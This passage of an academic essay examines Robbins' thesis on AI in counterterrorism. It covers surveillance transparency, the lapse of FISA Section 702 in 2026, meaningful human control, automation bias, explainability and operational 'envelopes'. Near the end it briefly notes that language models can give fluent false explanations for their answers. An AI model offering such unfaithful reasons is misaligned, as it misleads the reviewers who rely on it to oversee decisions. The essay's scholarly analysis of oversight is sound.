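People who believe the state is watching may avoid things they have every right to do, such as joining a protest group. Robbins counts this chilling effect as a harm to freedom, even for people whose data no agency has collected. As evidence, he cites a Pew Research Center poll in which a quarter of Americans had changed their online behaviour. The 2015 survey found this among 25% of adults who had heard of the surveillance programmes, which was 22% of all adults. A more important limit is that a change of behaviour could mean anything from choosing a more private app to giving up political activity.

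These people changed their habits after the programmes became public, which might seem a reason to keep such programmes secret. Robbins and Henschke reply that citizens stay worried because they know about the surveillance but not what protects them from it. That is plausible where the protection is good, but a fuller account of poor protection would give people more reason to be careful.

Openness also helps terrorists avoid detection. Robbins and Henschke do not ask for full disclosure, and they value transparency only as a means to representation. They allow an agency to keep quiet about how it stopped a particular plot, but they say it should report its overall success and explain how it selected and redacted what it published.

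This works for totals, which give a terrorist little to act on. Filters are harder to disclose, because if a government announces that it keeps all messages from one encrypted app, terrorists will use another. But someone must examine the filter's description to apply the test of just cause. One solution is to publish the kinds of grounds on which an agency may set up a filter and show the filters themselves to a court or watchdog. Outsiders should also check reports of success, given how far the NSA reduced its claims in 2013.

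### Where the law stands in late 2026

Section 702, the main American law in dispute, requires US companies to hand over foreigners' messages. This is targeted collection in Robbins' terms, but it is done on a very large scale and includes many Americans' messages. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

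Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the collection has not stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and that in March the surveillance court reportedly approved the programme for a year. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

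Supporters want to renew the law before the newly elected Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. As of 18 November, it was unclear whether the bill would include the renewal. In June, two senior Republican senators had also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap. Such an order would be worse for representation than a hurried vote, because Congress would not vote on it at all.

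Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups want officials to get a warrant before they search the stored data for Americans' communications. This dispute concerns the fourth stage in Robbins' email example, while his tests mostly concern the filter. At the fourth stage he asks only that analysts use data for the purpose that justified collecting it. That leaves a gap, because a filter aimed at a foreign suspect may be just and still collect messages from Americans who have done nothing wrong. A warrant rule would protect those Americans, but not innocent foreigners.

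The public now gets some of the information that Robbins and Henschke asked for. ODNI (2026), the office of the US Director of National Intelligence, published its thirteenth annual surveillance statistics in April. The FBI's figures show that its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, a 34% increase that ODNI called slight. These figures count searches, so they don't show how many Americans' messages are stored. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. That percentage doesn't show how many attacks the programme has prevented. The court order that keeps the collection going was still secret in early December, although the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had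 asked the government in the spring to publish it.

The programme depends on private companies. They may challenge an order before the surveillance court, but the court can hold them in contempt if they disobey. Robbins would accept this compulsion where a company already stores the data for its customers. His test of proper authority is less useful against data brokers. Nobody has forced them to keep data, so the objection to the government buying location data has to rest on his other tests. The civil liberties groups want Congress to stop the purchases as part of any renewal.

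Murray and Fussey explain that under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can require telecommunications operators to retain communications data on almost everyone in the country for up to 12 months. Unlike Section 702, the act has no expiry date, and in 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for bulk datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. Robbins' test of proper authority would rule out compulsory retention even if the state used the data only for counterterrorism. The purposes Murray and Fussey list also include preventing disorder and collecting taxes, so a terrorist threat could not justify everything the act allows.

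## Can humans control security decisions made by opaque algorithms?

Even if an agency collects its data justly and its program works, someone has to answer for what the program decides. In the second half of his thesis, Robbins considers whether anyone can take that responsibility. His central term, meaningful human control, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons.

### A term from the weapons debate

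Article 36, a British group that campaigns for the regulation of weapons, started from the premise that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable. It also held that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a paper for the group, Roff and Moyes (2016) treated the phrase as open to negotiation, without settling how far a person may be from an attack, in distance or time, and still control it. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists the factors Roff and Moyes thought essential, which include predictable technology, accurate information for users and a chance to intervene in time.

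States have since agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the agreement goes no further.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define the term more exactly with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons that people would consider relevant. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must both understand what the machine can do and know that they will have to answer for it. The tracing condition can fail even when no one means harm. The programmers may know the machine's limits but assume that the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the machine can do. The same problem could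 arise between a software company and the intelligence agency that buys its product.

When Robbins discusses explanations, he defines control more simply, as people's ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an output. He examines two popular ways of giving them this ability, a veto and an explanation. He and van Wynsberghe also reject a third proposal, building moral reasoning into the machine, because it has no clear practical benefit and a machine cannot bear responsibility.

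### The reviewer with a veto

A human "in the loop" must approve each output before anything happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop the process. Suppose software labels a traveller a terrorist, and an analyst finds nothing in the file to support the label. Robbins argues that the analyst still has no good ground for overruling it, since the agency uses the software precisely because it detects patterns that people miss, and so the easiest course is to confirm the label.

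In 2023 Robbins added a real case. The United States revoked Eyal Weizman's permission to travel there without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The official who dealt with him didn't know why it had flagged him, and wanted 15 years of his travel history to find out.

Psychological biases make the reviewer's position worse. Automation bias is the tendency to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has given an answer. When an automated system is wrong, people who use it do worse than people with the same evidence and no system. Confirmation bias has a similar effect, because an operator told that a man has a gun will look for the gun. Robbins takes an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a drone operator watches people load bales of hay onto a truck but sees rifles because the software has recommended a strike. A person on the loop also becomes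 less ready to intervene. After six months in a car that has driven itself perfectly, few owners would be quick enough to take over in an emergency.

These objections are strong when a reviewer sees only a flag and a button, but weaker when the reviewer has to make a separate case. An agency could forbid analysts to cite the score and require them to write down evidence that would justify the listing without it. It could also add flags it knows are false to the queue and count how many the analysts reject. Robbins doesn't want to remove people from the process, but he thinks it is disingenuous to hold them responsible for errors they were badly placed to catch.

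### The dilemma of explanations

If reviewers lack grounds for a decision, the software might be able to supply them. Robbins imagines two explanations for putting someone on a terrorist watch list. In the first, the person is Muslim, lives in a poor neighbourhood and likes *The Godfather*. In the second, the person often uses the word "jihad" in online forums, has downloaded issues of the jihadist magazine *Inspire* and frequently communicates over Telegram. A reviewer should reject the first explanation and may accept the second.

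But to tell them apart, the reviewer must already know which considerations justify a listing. Robbins argues that an agency that knows this can write the considerations into ordinary rule-based software and doesn't need machine learning. An explanation therefore helps humans control the decision only where the learned model is unnecessary.

The last step doesn't follow, because an analyst can immediately reject *The Godfather* as a reason without being able to name everything that would justify putting someone on the list. A set of good reasons also doesn't settle how to weigh them. Thirty yes-or-no considerations have more than a billion combinations, and experts who agree on all thirty may disagree about many of the combinations. People could choose the considerations and let a training procedure set the weights. If the resulting model is simple enough to read, people can inspect it even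 though its weights were learned. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using such models in high-stakes decisions instead of using opaque models and trying to explain them.

Another of Robbins' examples counts against the dilemma. To illustrate the tracking condition, he describes someone who keeps downloading *Inspire* and searches for ways to evade surveillance, but is writing a doctoral thesis on counterterrorism. The thesis changes the verdict, although the downloads and searches were relevant. Someone writing rules would have to foresee this and every other innocent explanation, while a reviewer only has to recognise one when it comes up in a case.

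Sometimes even a full list of reasons doesn't settle which decision to make. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that such cases cause problems for both tracking and tracing. A better explanation would not help the reviewer in these cases, and someone would still have to make the decision and answer for it.

*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) describes a more modest role for the reviewer. A decision-maker can refute a machine's explanation by finding it incorrect or incomplete, and neither requires a theory of what makes someone a terrorist. If the explanation for flagging a woman includes a trip to Syria in March, but her employer can show that she was at work in Leeds all month, the explanation is incorrect. She is also the person most likely to notice the mistake. Robbins intends explanations for the system's user and treats the subject's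 chance to contest a decision as a separate goal. For a no-fly list, giving the subject that chance may be the better argument for explanations.

Robbins is more convincing when he says that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, regardless of who or what makes it. Even a human analyst with an excellent record would owe the listed person reasons. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for AI ethics, also questions whether explicability is a moral principle like the others, and suggests that avoiding harm may matter far more in national security. Robbins accepts that explanations are useful for research. If an explanation shows that a model flags people for looking up a material that no agency has listed, investigators can find out whether the material is used to make bombs.

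Robbins called explainable AI a theoretical idea without a current solution, though he noted promising progress. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes the work of the time as building simplified models that approximate a system's true criteria. These models can help a trained user predict when the system will fail, or answer questions such as whether it would still have flagged a man who had made one fewer trip. Their basic weakness is that an approximation might point to the man's travel when the system really relied on the district where his family lives.

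More recent work also tries to trace the computations inside a network, but there is still no general method for extracting a model's true reasons. In 2025 researchers were still arguing about when explanations deserve trust. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes criteria for robust explanations, and the title of *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) is a warning. Large language models can also write fluent reasons for almost any answer, whether or not those reasons helped produce it. A fluent false explanation may be worse than none for a reviewer prone to automation bias.

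### Opening the bag

Robbins proposes using opaque systems only for outputs that need no explanation to justify them, and only inside an envelope. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the idea to explain why some machines succeed. A dishwasher works well because engineers built a closed box around a simple task, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink would have to handle everything in the kitchen, including a tablet computer that looks like a plate.

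Robbins argues that people should use a machine only within an envelope, which means they must know its training data, possible inputs, possible outputs, function and boundaries, and restrict its use accordingly. For example, they may use a robot to detonate roadside bombs where there is nobody to hurt, even if they know very little about how it does so.

Robbins's airport example is a program that looks for weapons in baggage. It learned from many x-ray images of bags, and it labels each new image "weapon" or "no weapon". Nobody knows how it tells them apart, but Robbins finds it acceptable if it is generally right. One of his reasons for accepting opaque mole classifiers, that their answers can be checked, also applies here. A biopsy shows whether the classifier was right about a mole, and an officer can open a bag to see whether it holds a weapon, which delays an innocent passenger by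 a few minutes.

However, it covers only the flagged bags. An airport can send test bags through to find out how many weapons the program misses. The airport also has to watch its staff. Robbins says that when software listening to emergency calls misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without the software. But in a footnote he credits his supervisor, Seumas Miller, with the worry that operators may stop listening for the signs themselves. Baggage screeners could become careless in the same way.

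Robbins contrasts such tools with a model that reads social media posts to find the people most at risk of radicalisation. He objects mainly to the model's vast number of possible inputs. But the number of inputs can't be the decisive difference, because suitcases vary endlessly too, and an agency could specify the format of a post as exactly as the format of an x-ray.

More importantly, the police can't check a flag for radicalisation as directly as they can open a bag. They might question a young man's friends or read his messages, which harms him if the flag was wrong. If he never attacks anyone, they won't know whether the model was mistaken or their investigation changed his mind. Robbins says it would be next to impossible to show that such a model makes fewer false accusations than human analysts. This difficulty supports his rule about outputs more than the envelope. An agency could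 define a clear envelope for the radicalisation model, and Robbins admits that envelopes don't settle which functions a machine should have.

Robbins doubts that anyone could build an envelope for most autonomous weapons, except perhaps in places without civilians. Nathan Wood (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that setting limits on the operation and its targets in advance can preserve responsibility and control even when a weapon selects and attacks targets without supervision. Those limits are close to an envelope, so the two disagree mainly about how much a commander can know beforehand. A commander can more easily specify incoming missiles over open sea than fighters in a town.

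For air strikes, Robbins suggests an algorithm that searches images for groups of armed people, so a human can verify that they are armed. But this puts the human in the same position as the operator who mistook hay for rifles. Even correctly confirming that the people were armed wouldn't show that they were terrorists.

### Face recognition inside an envelope

In the subtitle of his 2021 chapter on facial recognition, Robbins rejects both a ban and a free-for-all. The tests in the thesis point to a similar middle position. A match between a passer-by and a photograph is a factual claim, which an officer can check against a passport. Deciding whom to put on the watchlist is a value judgement, and officials can give reasons for each name. An envelope for these cameras would therefore have to specify who may be on the list and where the cameras may operate, as well as how the software works.

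Robbins says that buyers of the software should also know how many faces the developers used to train it and the age, ethnicity and sex of those people. A system trained only on old white men will work badly for young black women.

Under the European Union's AI Act, police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as preventing a foreseeable terrorist attack or finding suspects in certain serious crimes. They generally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. Britain gives its police more freedom. London's Metropolitan Police won a legal challenge and can continue to use the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Banning won't give facial recognition a conscience*. The immigration service's new rules on watchlists and accuracy thresholds look more like an envelope, but the service wrote these rules itself.

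The published results from Croydon don't show how accurate the cameras were, because the numbers of arrests and passers-by don't measure how many alerts were false or how many wanted people the cameras missed. To measure the misses, the police would have to put volunteers on a test watchlist and send them past the cameras. Robbins wants machines to have a defined function partly so that people can test how well they perform it.

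### What a good record can justify

Robbins makes a concession for a proven message filter, but he doesn't extend it to labelling a person a terrorist. He compares the program to a sniper who has never killed a civilian and then shoots a child. When her superior asks why she did it, she can't answer by citing her perfect record. Similarly, a program's record doesn't explain why a particular person belongs on a watch list.

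This is partly because keeping a message differs from putting someone on a no-fly list. The message may sit unread on a server, while the listed person can't board a plane. An analyst can also read the message and delete it, much as an officer can open a bag to check it. Perhaps an algorithm's good record can justify an intrusion when it is small and leads to a check that does little harm to innocent people. Police already treat sniffer dogs this way. A dog can't give reasons, but its training may justify searching a car, though not sending anyone to prison.

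This doesn't fully reconcile Robbins' two positions. He lists surveillance, detention and killing among the acts that require an explanation, and an agency that keeps people's messages is surveilling them. A filter trained on terrorists' messages also labels each message as suspicious or harmless. And an agency may store a wrongly selected message for years before anyone reads it, if anyone ever does.

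Robbins could withdraw the concession or accept that reliability sometimes justifies small, reversible intrusions. The second option seems better. It would let an agency use an opaque score to decide which existing files to reread first, but not to put anyone on a no-fly list.

### Models with no fixed function

In the thesis, Robbins wrote that general AI was "not even on the horizon" and compared discussing its ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat. That forecast has held up poorly, since governments now use general-purpose models that can translate, summarise, write software and answer questions on almost any subject. He also objected that a general system accepts unlimited inputs and performs many tasks, so it can't have the kind of envelope he requires. This objection doesn't depend on the forecast and, taken strictly, would exclude the models governments already use.

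Robbins imagines a digital assistant, similar to these models, that helps intelligence analysts search for terrorists. Analysts would use it differently if they knew that a simple search could trigger an evaluation that puts someone on a no-fly list. If they also don't know which data the assistant consults, they can't use their own judgement, so they become a rubber stamp.

An agency could still put an envelope around one use of a general model. It might give the model only intercepted Russian speech, accept only translations from it, and have linguists check a sample. This is compatible with Robbins' view that a driverless car as a whole and each algorithm inside it need their own envelopes.

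Two problems would remain. Developers of general models rarely disclose all their training data, so the agency would lack one of the five things it has to know. The model would also keep all its other abilities. If an analyst asks the translation tool whether the speaker sounds dangerous, it will probably answer. Unless the software blocks such questions, the agency may drift from translating to judging people without deciding to.

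### Keeping value judgements for people

Robbins ends the thesis with four necessary conditions for meaningful human control in counterterrorism:

- The state trains the algorithm on data that it collected in keeping with liberal democratic values.
- Through active transparency, the people whom the state is supposed to protect help to legitimise the tasks it gives to AI.
- The state doesn't delegate outputs that require explanations.
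- The state has created an envelope for the algorithm.

The third condition does not specify which outputs require explanations. Robbins hypothesises that they are value judgements with morally significant consequences, such as a decision to surveil, detain or shoot a suspect who may not be a terrorist. On this view, machines should not make value judgements.

In his later work, Robbins broadens the concept of control and states his hypothesis more firmly. The thesis had concentrated on the person using an algorithm, but in 2023 he distinguished the control that designers, operators, governments and the people subject to the algorithm each need. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, similarly wants policymakers to distinguish the ways humans can control military AI.

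In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins argues for the hypothesis directly. He says that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, and that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. He also argues that machines shouldn't be in a position to change our values, and that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI can't provide.

The boundary between facts and values may not protect the people Robbins is worried about. A program can predict a 3% chance that a man will take part in an attack, without labelling him dangerous, and an official can decide that 3% is enough for the no-fly list. A human has then made the value judgement, but the man still doesn't know why his figure is 3% when his neighbour's is close to zero. The state's duty to justify what it does to him covers this case better than a ban on evaluation by algorithms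 does. It also allows harmless evaluations, such as a chess program's rating of a move.

Robbins' last reason is harder to assess now that language models can produce plausible considerations on request. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent can give reasons. On their view, a model's paragraph about a suspect is not yet a reason for putting him on a list. An official would have to check its facts and put forward the case as their own.
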